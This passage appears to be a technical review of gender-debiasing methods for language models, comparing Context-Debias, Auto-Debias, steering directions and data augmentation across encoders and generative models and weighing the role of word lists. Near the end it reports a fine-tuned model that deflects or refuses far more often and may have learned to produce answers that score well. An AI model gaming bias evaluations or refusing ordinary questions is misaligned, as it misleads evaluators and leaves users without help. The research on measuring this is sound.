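An experiment could compare English and German lists on the same multilingual model, then keep the English lists and add German sentences to the drift penalty. It would need to use the full set of gender pairs rather than samples of 40, and to test separately how well the model handles German. With the German lists, it could also treat generic forms such as "Lehrer" first as target words and then as attribute words, to see how much that choice affects the results.

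## Does the effect carry over to other models, including large generative ones?

Kaneko and Bollegala applied Context-Debias to five models with the same word lists and news sentences. Some models lost almost no language ability, but others lost a great deal. Word coverage cannot explain this difference, so the cause must lie in the models or the training settings. All five are encoders, which compute embeddings for a complete text. Generative models, which write text one token at a time, raise further problems, and only one known study reports results for Context-Debias on them.

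### Five encoders, one pair of lists

The table shows the SEAT scores for the recommended version and the average score on five language tasks. Each cell gives the score before and after debiasing.

| Model | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | Average of five language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04, 0.68 | 0.18, −0.09 | 0.81, 0.60 | 75.8, 74.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21, 0.51 | 1.34, 0.15 | 1.01, 0.02 | 80.6, 68.7 |
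| ALBERT | 0.30, 0.16 | 0.48, 0.02 | 1.12, 0.18 | 79.2, 67.5 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26, 0.70 | 0.31, −0.83 | 0.74, −0.66 | 70.9, 71.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16, 0.33 | 0.46, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.15 | 72.0, 73.6 |

ELECTRA had little measured bias to begin with, and two of its three SEAT scores rose. None of its scores was statistically significant afterwards.

DistilBERT and ELECTRA had higher average scores on the five language tasks after debiasing, but only because of a pronoun test with so few examples that Kaneko and Bollegala call the improvement insignificant. On the other four tasks, the average fell by 0.4 points for BERT and DistilBERT, by 0.8 for ELECTRA, and by about 15 for RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa's accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 71.8% to 53.8%, when guessing would score about 50%.

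The SEAT scores in the table are also only for the last layer. After debiasing, the average across all layers was 0.61 for RoBERTa on SEAT-8 and 0.48 for ALBERT on SEAT-7, compared with 0.02 at the last layer in both cases. Kaneko and Bollegala give no such averages for the original models, so the overall reduction is unknown, but bias remained in the earlier layers of both models.

### Why did RoBERTa and ALBERT lose so much?

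Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that RoBERTa and ALBERT are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lose what they learned in pretraining. Their results rule out the choice of words as the cause, because the average language score was just as low with randomly assigned lists (66.5 for RoBERTa and 66.7 for ALBERT). All six versions of the method did similar damage, whichever layers and words they penalised.

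The training settings are a plausible cause. Kaneko and Bollegala report using one learning rate and one pair of weights, 0.2 and 0.8, for all five models. They chose these settings by a bias score, which would not have revealed lost language ability. The same weights can also have different effects in different models. If one model's embeddings were all twice as long as another's, its dot products would be four times as large, and the debiasing loss, which squares them, would be sixteen times as large. The drift penalty sums squared distances, so for the same proportional change it would be only four times as large. Debiasing would therefore count four times as much relative to the drift penalty, even with the same weights.

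Other work suggests that RoBERTa and ALBERT can be debiased by fine-tuning without severe damage. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tuned four encoders to predict missing words, with a loss that emphasises the groups on which the model does worst. In one of their main experiments, RoBERTa then had a StereoSet language modelling score of 90.0, ALBERT 87.7 and BERT 85.4. This score is easier to preserve than the ones Kaneko and Bollegala used, because the training itself consists of predicting words. Even so, the result suggests that the damage depends on the objective and settings as well as the model.

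Kaneko and Bollegala also describe ALBERT as over-debiased and RoBERTa as under-debiased, referring to their plot of how similar stereotype words are to feminine and masculine words. After debiasing, ALBERT's words clustered around zero, while RoBERTa's were spread from zero to about one. The words in both models lost their original arrangement, whereas those in the other three models kept a similar arrangement and moved towards zero.

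RoBERTa may be "under-debiased" despite having the largest overall fall in its SEAT scores, because the plot shows similarity to each gender separately, whereas SEAT measures the difference between the two. Its words may have become more equally similar to both genders without becoming orthogonal to gendered words.

### Later tests on encoders

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) tested debiased versions of BERT and RoBERTa, including some made with Context-Debias, on edited gender items from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. They also calculated a second set of scores that gave equal weight to four aspects of gender stereotypes (personality, attitudes, roles and physical characteristics). The table shows the scores before and after Context-Debias, where 50 is ideal.

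| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs, reweighted | StereoSet, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.0, 57.4 | 62.2, 56.6 | 60.9, 58.4 | 61.0, 54.4 |
| RoBERTa | 60.3, 56.5 | 69.2, 68.5 | 70.0, 60.8 | 66.5, 66.9 |

BERT improved on StereoSet and RoBERTa on CrowS-Pairs, so which model the method appears to help depends on the benchmark. Neither benchmark has more than about 220 edited items, which gives each score a standard error of more than three points. The reweighted scores are even less certain, because only about 22 of the CrowS-Pairs items concern personality or physical characteristics, yet they carry half the weight. RoBERTa's fall from 70.0 to 60.8 could therefore depend on a few sentences. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did not measure language ability, so their results do not show whether RoBERTa lost some of it as the bias score improved, as happened in the original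 experiments.

Other debiasing methods seem to have more consistent effects across closely related encoders. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) applied six methods, not including Context-Debias, to BERT and two models of similar design trained on only about 100 million words. The methods mostly shifted bias in the same direction in all three models, but by different amounts. For the small model that took less compute to train, the combined changes in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98 with those in BERT. However, this correlation is calculated using the combination of the two measures that agrees best between the models, and it tends to be high when only a handful of methods are compared.

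### What changes in a generative model?

A generative model such as Llama predicts each token from the text before it. In "The nurse said she was tired", its embedding of "nurse" would be the same if the pronoun were "he", whereas BERT's embedding can depend on the pronoun. This removes one source of gender information from the target word but also makes the method's averages less informative. When a sentence begins with "She", the model has no earlier words to use, so the embedding of "She" is identical in every such sentence and averaging over hundreds of them adds no information.

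Words split into several tokens are also harder to handle in generative models, because the method averages the embeddings of the fragments. If a tokeniser splits "midwife" into "mid" and "wife", BERT can use the second fragment when it represents the first. A generative model represents "mid" before it reaches "wife", so half of the average comes from a fragment that could equally belong to "midnight". Many generative models also treat "She", "she" and "she" with a space in front as different tokens, whereas the version of BERT that Kaneko and Bollegala used ignores capitalisation.

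The last layer poses a different problem. A generative model uses a word's embedding there to predict the next token, so the vectors for "he" and "she" partly represent words that can follow either, such as "was" and "said". Making "nurse" orthogonal to both vectors could make it harder for the model to predict "was" after "nurse", even though that prediction has nothing to do with gender. These difficulties follow from how the models work, but no known experiment has measured how much they affect Context-Debias.

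Developers also need to know about bias in whole answers, such as job recommendations. The Context-Debias loss has no term for generated text. An answer depends on many predictions in sequence, most of them at positions where no listed word occurs.

Finally, the method needs access to the model's parameters, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's website or API. With open models, the obstacle is memory and computing power. The drift penalty requires a second copy of the model or a store of its original embeddings. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, before counting the extra memory needed for training. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) used counterfactual data augmentation as a baseline for Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, but trained only a small set of added parameters for it because computing resources were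 limited.

### Context-Debias on a question-answering benchmark

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *CatRAG*, ran Context-Debias on three generative models as a baseline for their own method. They tested Llama-3.2-1B from Meta, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and Gemma-3-1B from Google on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short passages. Each question offers a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "unknown". When the passage does not settle the matter, "unknown" is correct. The bias score is

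$$BS = \frac{\#SC - \#SI}{\text{Total}}$$

where $\#SC$ and $\#SI$ are the numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers. Zero means that the model chooses both equally often. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the bias score, each before and after Context-Debias, on 1,000 questions of each kind.

| Questions | Llama, accuracy | Llama, bias | gpt-oss, accuracy | gpt-oss, bias | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, bias |
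|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 52.3, 67.8 | 0.59, 0.25 | 56.8, 72.0 | 0.52, 0.20 | 53.6, 69.1 | 0.57, 0.23 |
| Nationality | 50.1, 65.3 | 0.61, 0.27 | 54.5, 69.6 | 0.54, 0.22 | 51.3, 66.8 | 0.59, 0.25 |
| Race | 51.2, 63.9 | 0.62, 0.29 | 55.4, 68.2 | 0.56, 0.24 | 52.3, 65.2 | 0.60, 0.27 |
| Race and gender | 42.1, 59.8 | 0.71, 0.35 | 46.8, 64.2 | 0.64, 0.30 | 43.5, 61.2 | 0.69, 0.33 |

On these figures, Context-Debias works well in generative models. It cut the bias score by at least half in every case and raised accuracy by 13 to 18 points, but most of the alternatives did better. Across all 4,000 questions, Llama had an accuracy of 64.2% and a bias score of 0.28 with Context-Debias, 68.5% and 0.19 with a method that only changes the prompt, and 80.7% and 0.01 with Ranjan and colleagues' own method.

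The results warrant caution because Ranjan and colleagues do not explain, in describing their experimental setup, which word lists they used or how they adapted an encoder method to generative models. The original lists cover only gender, yet nationality bias fell almost as much as gender bias. Either Ranjan and colleagues wrote new lists for nationality and race, or the training made the models choose "unknown" more often whatever the subject. In the second case, the improvement would have little to do with the words on the lists.

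The improvements are also unusually uniform. For each kind of question, the gain in accuracy differs by no more than 0.4 points between the three models, although one has about twenty times as many parameters as the others. With 1,000 questions, chance would usually produce larger differences. Kaneko and Bollegala found far less consistency across five models that were much more alike. Llama's baseline accuracy on the gender questions is also reported inconsistently, as 52.3% in the main results and 48.9% in a later experiment. The second figure is the same as its average over all four kinds of question.

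The bias score is also hard to interpret. Llama's accuracy was 48.9%, so it answered 51.1% of the questions wrongly. If "unknown" were always the correct answer, the bias score could not exceed 0.511, but the reported score is 0.63. The sample must include questions that the passage answers, and some of the answers counted as stereotypical must be correct.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports separate scores for the two kinds of question when Auto-Debias, another method designed for encoders, is applied to two Llama models. With Auto-Debias, one of the models was 91.1% accurate when the passage settled the answer and 54.6% accurate when it did not. With a method that modifies the prompt, the same model scored 73.0% and 87.7%. The prompt method has the higher average, but partly because it makes the model less likely to give an answer, even when the passage supports one. Without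 a similar breakdown for Context-Debias, we cannot tell whether it made the models fairer or only less likely to give an answer.

### Other recent comparisons

Context-Debias is missing from most recent comparisons on generative models. The 2021 survey by Meade and colleagues, which covered GPT-2 as well as encoders, had already left it out. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) also omits it, comparing eleven earlier methods, all from 2024 or later, on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

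Results for other older methods show how poorly success in BERT predicts success elsewhere. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report gender scores on CrowS-Pairs for one encoder and two generative models:

| Model | Original | Data augmentation | Nullspace projection | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.0 | 56.1 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
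| GPT-2 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Llama-2 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 60.4 | 54.9 |

Nullspace projection brought BERT's score close to the ideal of 50 but did not improve Llama-2's. Self-Debias, which uses a description of the unwanted behaviour instead of a word list, improved the scores of BERT and Llama-2 but hardly changed GPT-2's. The differences between methods are often smaller than the benchmark's sampling error, so their exact ranking is uncertain.

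Data augmentation is easier to transfer than Context-Debias because it changes the training text and makes no assumptions about embeddings. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* describes a version in which a larger model rewrites the gender-swapped sentences to make them more natural, though the method still needs a list of gendered words. The researchers report that it reduced bias in BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B without a loss of language modelling ability.

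### Do chosen words still matter?

Researchers can also find a gender direction inside a generative model and remove it while the model runs. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, did this for eight models with between 1.8 and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences about people and asked which gender the sentence indicated. For a prompt $x$, they calculated

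$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$$

where each probability is a total over a fixed list of tokens. The female list has eleven entries, including "she", "women", "girl" and the symbol ♀, and the male list has eleven counterparts. The difference between the model's internal states for prompts with high and low scores, weighted by the scores, gives the gender direction. They then subtracted each state's component along it, the same operation as in hard debiasing.

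This approach needs no list of stereotyped occupations, and its attribute list is much shorter than the one in Context-Debias. But it still defines gender with words chosen in advance. The sentences also depend on word lists, because ChatGPT generated them from adjectives associated with each gender.

The typical size of $s_x$ fell in all eight models, by between 41% (OLMo-2-7B) and 97% (Mistral-Nemo-12B). The token lists were the same throughout, so the effect again depended heavily on the model. These figures overstate the reduction in unfairness because about half of the sentences kept words such as "she", for which "female" is the correct answer. A model that scores near zero can no longer answer such questions reliably.

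The direction captured gender in words outside the token lists. When Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B what people with various first names did for a living, feminine and masculine names fell on opposite sides of it, although neither list contains a name. Removing the direction narrowed the gender gap for most of the job titles with the largest gaps, including "nurse" and "software engineer".

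The direction transferred less well to another kind of prompt. In a task where Qwen-1.8B had to fill a gap with a pronoun, the direction still correlated with the model's bias (0.82), but most prompts appeared more feminine than they were. The correction was therefore too weak for sentences biased towards men, and making it stronger did not help. Cyberey and colleagues had to re-centre the measurements with a third of the new task's examples before the correction worked properly, and a developer who cannot foresee the task would not have those examples.

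The choice of prompts matters for other concepts too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that different types of prompt produce different directions, which vary in how well they control the model. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) explains that two sets of prompts meant to differ in one concept often also differ in length, grammar or format, and the resulting direction may capture those differences instead.

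The choice of words had a small effect on Ranjan and colleagues' own method, which also relies on a projection. When they built it from gendered words alone, leaving out occupations, Llama's accuracy on the gender questions fell from 81.2% to 78.4%.

The choice of text can change what a direction represents. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) follows Cyberey and colleagues in deriving a gender direction from sentences with explicit gender markers. For race, it compares texts in African American Language with texts in White Mainstream English. The resulting direction represents race through dialect, so it may miss a bias that the model shows when a name or an explicit description reveals a person's race.

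## Which other methods need word lists, and can the lists be avoided?

Whether a debiasing method needs a word list depends on how it identifies the bias it should remove. Methods at every stage use word lists, and one in-processing method uses none, although Tokpo and colleagues link the need for predefined words to in-processing techniques such as Context-Debias. Newer methods shorten the lists or replace them with definitions, prompts or generated text, but people still have to choose what goes into these.

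### Lists at every stage

| Method | Stage | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data augmentation | Pre-processing | Pairs of gendered words to swap |
| Context-Debias | In-processing | Attribute words and target words |
| Dropout regularisation | In-processing | Nothing about gender |
| SentenceDebias | Post-processing | Pairs of attribute words |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Post-processing | Examples labelled by gender |

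Data augmentation needs a list of word pairs to swap, such as he/she, but no target list. If a sentence about a midwife contains "she", the swapped copy contains "he", so the model is trained on "midwife" with both pronouns even if nobody thought of midwives in advance. Missing attribute words do cause problems. If "heiress" has no partner on the list, "The heiress sold her house" becomes "The heiress sold his house".

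SentenceDebias finds its bias directions by swapping the attribute word in a sentence for its counterpart and comparing the two embeddings, so it needs no list of occupations either.

Nullspace projection trains its classifiers on embeddings labelled as feminine or masculine, so it needs labels rather than a word list. For static embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position along the direction from "he" to "she", which required only two pronouns instead of a list. For ordinary sentences, a developer could label those that contain feminine or masculine words, but this would again require a word list.

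Dropout uses no information about gender, so developers cannot target it at gender bias. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, it raised BERT's average score on six SEAT tests from 0.35 to 0.42 but lowered ALBERT's from 0.28 to 0.24. Data augmentation, which uses a word list, lowered BERT's average to 0.25 but raised ALBERT's to 0.30, so these results do not show that having a list helps. A developer who chooses the dropout rate by its effect on SEAT still relies on the test's word lists.

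Unlike Tokpo and colleagues, Guo and colleagues place both dropout and data augmentation in the pretraining stage. Even within that stage, only data augmentation needs a word list.

### Combining several lists

The conceptors of Sedoc and Ungar, which shrink each direction according to how much the listed words vary along it, make the result less dependent on any single list. A user can build one conceptor from pronouns and another from family terms, then combine them with an operation that corresponds to a logical "or". Suppose the first conceptor alone would leave a fraction $p$ of a word's component along some direction, and the second would leave $q$. If both have the same axes, the combination leaves

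$$\frac{1}{1/p + 1/q - 1}$$

If each list alone would leave half, the combination leaves a third. If the words on the second list do not vary in that direction, $q$ is 1 and the result is $p$, so an uninformative list does no harm. But the result never exceeds the smaller of $p$ and $q$, so if the words on one list vary in age as well as gender, the combination removes age too, and no other list can restore it. Combining lists therefore helps with missing words but not with unsuitable ones, and someone still has to write the lists and decide how to group them.

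### Definitions instead of lists

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, used dictionary definitions as a guide to what a word should mean. Their method trains an encoder $E$ that turns a static embedding $w$ into a debiased one. From the debiased version, one decoder has to reconstruct the original embedding, and another has to produce an embedding of the word's definition, $s$. A third condition deals with the bias. It first removes from $w$ the part that points in the same direction as the definition:

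$$\phi = w - (w \cdot \hat{s})\,\hat{s}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is $s$ rescaled to length 1. Training then minimises

$$J_a = \bigl( E(\phi) \cdot E(w) \bigr)^2$$

which pushes the debiased embedding towards orthogonality with whatever the definition leaves out. As a made-up example, let the two axes represent gender and medicine, with "nurse" = (−1, 3) and its definition = (0, 1). The remainder $\phi$ is (−1, 0), which is pure gender. But the formula contains nothing specific to gender. If "nurse" also had a component for night shifts, which the definition did not mention, the method would treat that as bias too.

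The definitions came from WordNet and covered between 54,528 and 64,779 training words, depending on the embeddings. Kaneko and Bollegala acknowledge that dictionaries omit new words and variant spellings. Their encoder can transform any embedding, so it also applies to words without a definition, but they give no separate results for such words.

The effect on gender bias was mixed. The association of mathematics with men fell from 0.85 to 0.53 in word2vec embeddings and from 1.14 to 0.86 in fastText, but rose from 0.43 to 0.82 in GloVe. The association of science with men changed in the same directions. On another set of GloVe embeddings, the method reduced this association only from 1.22 to 1.05, while hard debiasing, which uses word lists, brought it to −0.11.

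Kaneko and Bollegala stress that only their method reduced all five associations in that comparison. However, one of the five links flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness, and another does the same for musical instruments and weapons. These two are hardly unfair biases, so reducing them is not clearly an improvement.

Definitions can also contain stereotypes. WordNet defines one sense of "nurse" as "a woman who is the custodian of children", and its definition of "homemaker" mentions a wife whose husband earns the family income. Even a neutral definition can bring in bias, because the method represents it as a weighted average of its words' original embeddings. Using definitions means that the dictionary's editors choose the words instead of the researchers. The experiments also covered only static embeddings, so they do not show whether definitions could replace the lists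 in a model like BERT.

### Searching for prompts that expose bias

Auto-Debias does not need a collection of debiasing sentences. Guo and colleagues argue that such a collection may not cover all the biases in a model, so they search for prompts that expose them. Each prompt goes between an attribute word, such as "he" or "she", and a gap that the model has to fill. The search starts with the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia and keeps the 100 prompts for which the model's predictions differ most depending on the attribute word. It then extends these prompts one word at a time, up to five words, keeping 100 at each length. Many of the resulting 500 prompts, such as "former united choice for", make no sense to a human reader.

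The search measures the difference between two sets of predictions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JSD = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} p_1(v) \log \frac{p_1(v)}{\bar{p}(v)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} p_2(v) \log \frac{p_2(v)}{\bar{p}(v)}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two sets are identical. The method searches for prompts that maximise the divergence, then fine-tunes the model to minimise it for those prompts.

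The words $v$ come from a list of stereotype words, and the pairs such as he/she come from a list of attribute words. Guo and colleagues took both lists from Context-Debias, so Auto-Debias still needs word lists even though it doesn't need the corpus. Guo and colleagues call careful selection of the words "crucial", say that existing lists have limited coverage, and note that there are still no lists for groups defined by education, literacy or income. They also found that using more attribute words made a model fairer but harmed its language ability.

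Auto-Debias reduced the average SEAT score from 0.35 to 0.14 for BERT, from 0.28 to 0.18 for ALBERT and from 0.67 to 0.20 for RoBERTa, with little change on most general language tasks. For BERT, scores on the two tests on mathematics and the arts did not improve on average. The word list seems to lack mathematics words, which could explain this. However, it also seems to lack the words used in the tests on science and the arts, and scores on those tests improved greatly.

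In *General Phrase Debiaser*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to phrases such as "mathematical theory". They chose seed words for mathematics, art and science, then collected similar phrases from the links on Wikipedia pages. Adding career terms from earlier work brought the total to 624 phrases. The gendered words again came from Context-Debias.

Shi and colleagues' phrase method reduced BERT's average SEAT score to 0.12. They list a score of 0.20 for Auto-Debias, but Guo and colleagues reported 0.14, so the advantage may be very small. The test also favours the phrase method, because Shi and colleagues chose the same subjects that SEAT covers and used SEAT's sentence templates to select the phrases. The result does not show how well the method would work for a subject that nobody had chosen in advance.

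### Describing the bias in words

Self-Debias adds a description of the unwanted behaviour to the prompt and lowers the probability of words that the description makes more likely. *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses simple instructions intended to work across many social groups. In one version, the model first explains which answers rely on invalid assumptions, then answers the question.

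These instructions can reduce bias in one task and increase it in another. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tested the version with explanations on WinoBias, a benchmark where a model chooses a pronoun for a person identified by occupation. Without the instruction, Llama-3.1 chose the stereotypical pronoun 25 percentage points more often than the other one. The instruction widened that gap to 71 points, but narrowed Llama-3.2's from 91 to 78. A developer still has to choose the wording, and it is harder to predict how a model will interpret that wording than to check what a list contains.

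### Rewriting the swapped sentences

Among the methods from 2026, *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* is closest to the older approach. It takes its gendered words from the list by Zhao and colleagues and uses a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite the swapped sentences.

A filter removes sentences that may be hard for the smaller model to learn from. For each sentence, it samples several rewritten versions, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. It then discards the 30% of sentences with the highest semantic entropy. The table shows the results. The ideal value for both bias scores is 50.

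| Model and measure | Original | Ordinary swapping | Swapping and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, StereoSet | 60.0 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| BERT, CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| BERT, language modelling | 79.9 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, StereoSet | 63.2 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | 51.5 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-2, language modelling | 77.5 | 69.6 | 75.3 |

Rewriting mainly repaired the damage that ordinary swapping did to language ability. It changed bias by at most a further 1.5 points, which is within the sampling error of these benchmarks. After fine-tuning for occupation prediction and natural language inference, models trained on rewritten sentences were about as biased as those trained on ordinary swapped sentences.

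The filter could miss a stereotype that the larger model had added to a fluent sentence, because semantic entropy measures uncertainty, not bias. The researchers also counted gendered words among GPT-2's predictions, but they used the same list for counting as for swapping, so they could not detect bias in gendered words missing from the list. They acknowledge that the method is limited to two genders.

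### Letting a model propose the stereotypes

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* automates more of the list. GPT-4 helps to suggest adjectives and nouns that may carry stereotypes, and the model that needs debiasing then ranks them. The method puts each candidate into templates such as "The gender of this gentle person is ...", and averages the probabilities that the model assigns to each group. It then calculates the entropy of the average:

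$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

For two genders, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.33. The method keeps the words with the lowest entropy, whose predictions are the most lopsided.

For Llama-3.1, the top five adjectives for gender were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet". All are stereotypically feminine, so a short list chosen this way can miss stereotypes about men. The top nouns included "cheerleader" but also "barrier-breaker" and "delegate", which are less obvious choices. Low entropy also does not always indicate unfairness. "Mother" would score very low because it is gendered by definition, so the method relies on a candidate list that excludes such words.

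The researchers tested the selection by comparing the embeddings of the chosen words with those of "male" and "man" and of "female" and "woman". The average gap between the two similarities for Llama-3.1's adjectives was 0.043 for the top five and 0.028 for all the candidates. For Llama-3.2's adjectives, the two gaps were almost equal (0.064 and 0.061). Llama-3.1's five feminine-sounding adjectives were on average closer to the male words than to the female ones, so similarity may be a poor check on what the words express.

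In a second test, they skipped the ranking and used the first word from each group of candidates. The final debiasing on StereoSet was generally weaker, which is better evidence that the ranking helps. They did not compare the selected words with a list written by people.

After selecting the words, the method looks for the neurons that contribute most to the bias, where a neuron is one of the numbers that enter the model's final layer. In the forward version, the model predicts a group from a stereotype word. The score for neuron $j$, with normal value $\bar{h}_j$, is

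$$\bar{h}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial h_j} \left[ \frac{1}{H(p \mid \alpha \bar{h}_j)} \right] d\alpha$$

The method scores each neuron by raising it from zero to its normal value and adding up how much more lopsided the prediction becomes. The backward version names a group in the sentence and measures how much the predicted stereotype words differ between groups. Both versions then set the highest-scoring neurons to a constant, without retraining.

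On WinoBias, the forward version cut Llama-3.1's gap from 25 points to 5, and the backward version cut it to 1. The StereoSet gender score improved from 77.3 to 68.8 with the forward version and 69.8 with the backward version, with almost no loss of language ability. Accuracy on ambiguous gender questions in BBQ rose only from 69.1% to 73.6% with the forward version and 70.7% with the backward version.

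*Debias It Yourself* tested the backward version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and obtained much worse results than the original paper. The WinoBias gap rose slightly, from 27.7 to 29.3 points, the CrowS-Pairs score from 65.2 to 67.2 and the StereoSet score from 58.3 to 61.1. *Debias It Yourself* was evaluating a competitor to its own method, and changes in prompts or scoring may also explain some of the difference. Even so, the large improvement in the original paper may depend on its set-up.

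### Teaching a procedure instead of a vocabulary

*Debias It Yourself* adapts five techniques that psychologists have used to reduce prejudice in people, each as a three-step procedure. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, imagines someone who contradicts it, and adds details about that person. A developer can put a procedure in the prompt, fine-tune the model on examples of it, or ask the model to revise its first answer.

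The training objective contains no attribute or target words, but the researchers built the training examples from lists. They chose nine kinds of bias, ten identities for each kind, five stereotype templates for each identity and ten everyday scenarios, which gives 9 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 4,500 combinations. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the templates, the biased sentences and the corrected responses. Each combination has three kinds of biased sentence and five kinds of correction, which makes 67,500 pairs in total. Each training run used 500 of them.

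GPT-5.5 then checked a sample of 1,000 pairs. Counting partial successes, it accepted 95.5% of the corrections as reducing bias, but only 89.8% of the supposedly biased sentences as valid examples of it. The researchers did not report a human review of the sample.

The published lists contain errors that these percentages do not reflect. The lists pair the age template "The [identity] are too old for new jobs" with all ten age groups, including infants and toddlers. In one gender template, men are better at sports than the named group, but "man" is one of the groups. The identities for socioeconomic status are all occupations, such as "nurse" and "lawyer". The researchers used the first five templates that the model generated for each kind of bias, without selecting the best. Llama may have corrected some odd combinations when it turned them into full sentences.

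The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The ideal value is 50 for the first two measures and zero for the WinoBias gap, which is in percentage points.

| Version | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2 | 58.3 | 27.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 64.2 | 56.9 | 26.1 |
| Revises its answer | 45.8 | 45.1 | 12.0 |
| Fine-tuned and revises | 49.1 | 43.9 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement came from revision, which doubles the time per answer. Fine-tuning on the generated examples did little by itself.

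When trained with this procedure on gender examples alone, Llama-3.1-8B also showed less bias on dimensions other than gender, with a largest reduction of 14.8%. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a percentage and the introduction gives it in percentage points, but the description of the measurement supports the percentage. On that reading, a model 15 points from the ideal would move to about 12.8 points from it. The effect is modest, and it shows transfer to new kinds of bias rather than to new words for the same kind.

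A low bias score can also mean that the model avoids the question. In an open-ended writing test, GPT-5.5 rated 50 responses from each version. Combining fine-tuning with revision cut the harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 6, but raised the score for refusing or deflecting from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. With revision alone, the deflection score was much lower (0.34), but the harm score was 0.76. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the model handles social cues differently or has just learned to produce answers that score well.

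### The case for explicit lists

Readers of the Context-Debias lists can see that "maid" is on both and that "lion" counts as masculine, and can correct these errors. The errors in the templates of *Debias It Yourself* were found in the same way, because the paper printed the templates. It is much harder to judge whether "former united choice for" is a suitable prompt or whether fixing a particular neuron removes only bias.

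A list also records a decision about what counts as bias. For example, someone has to judge whether "beard" should keep its association with men, and people who disagree can point to the entry. Methods without such a list still involve this judgement, but it may depend on a dictionary's wording or a language model's interpretation of "stereotype".

However, a published list may not have been checked. Context-Debias, Auto-Debias, General Phrase Debiaser and the 2026 augmentation method all rely on the gendered words of Zhao and colleagues, so mistakes in that list may affect all four. If none of them reduces an association, the shared list could be the reason.

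Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers trace where the words in their lists come from, examine them before use, and publish them with the reasons for choosing them. For Context-Debias, such a record could give each word's source, its intended meaning, and the number of sentences in the debiasing corpus that contain it. Anyone working with medical texts would then see, for example, that "host" is on the list only as the counterpart of "hostess".

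Documenting a word list makes unsuitable words easier to find, but not missing ones. Language models could help find missing words by proposing candidates, which people would then sort into stereotypes, words gendered by definition and words to leave alone.
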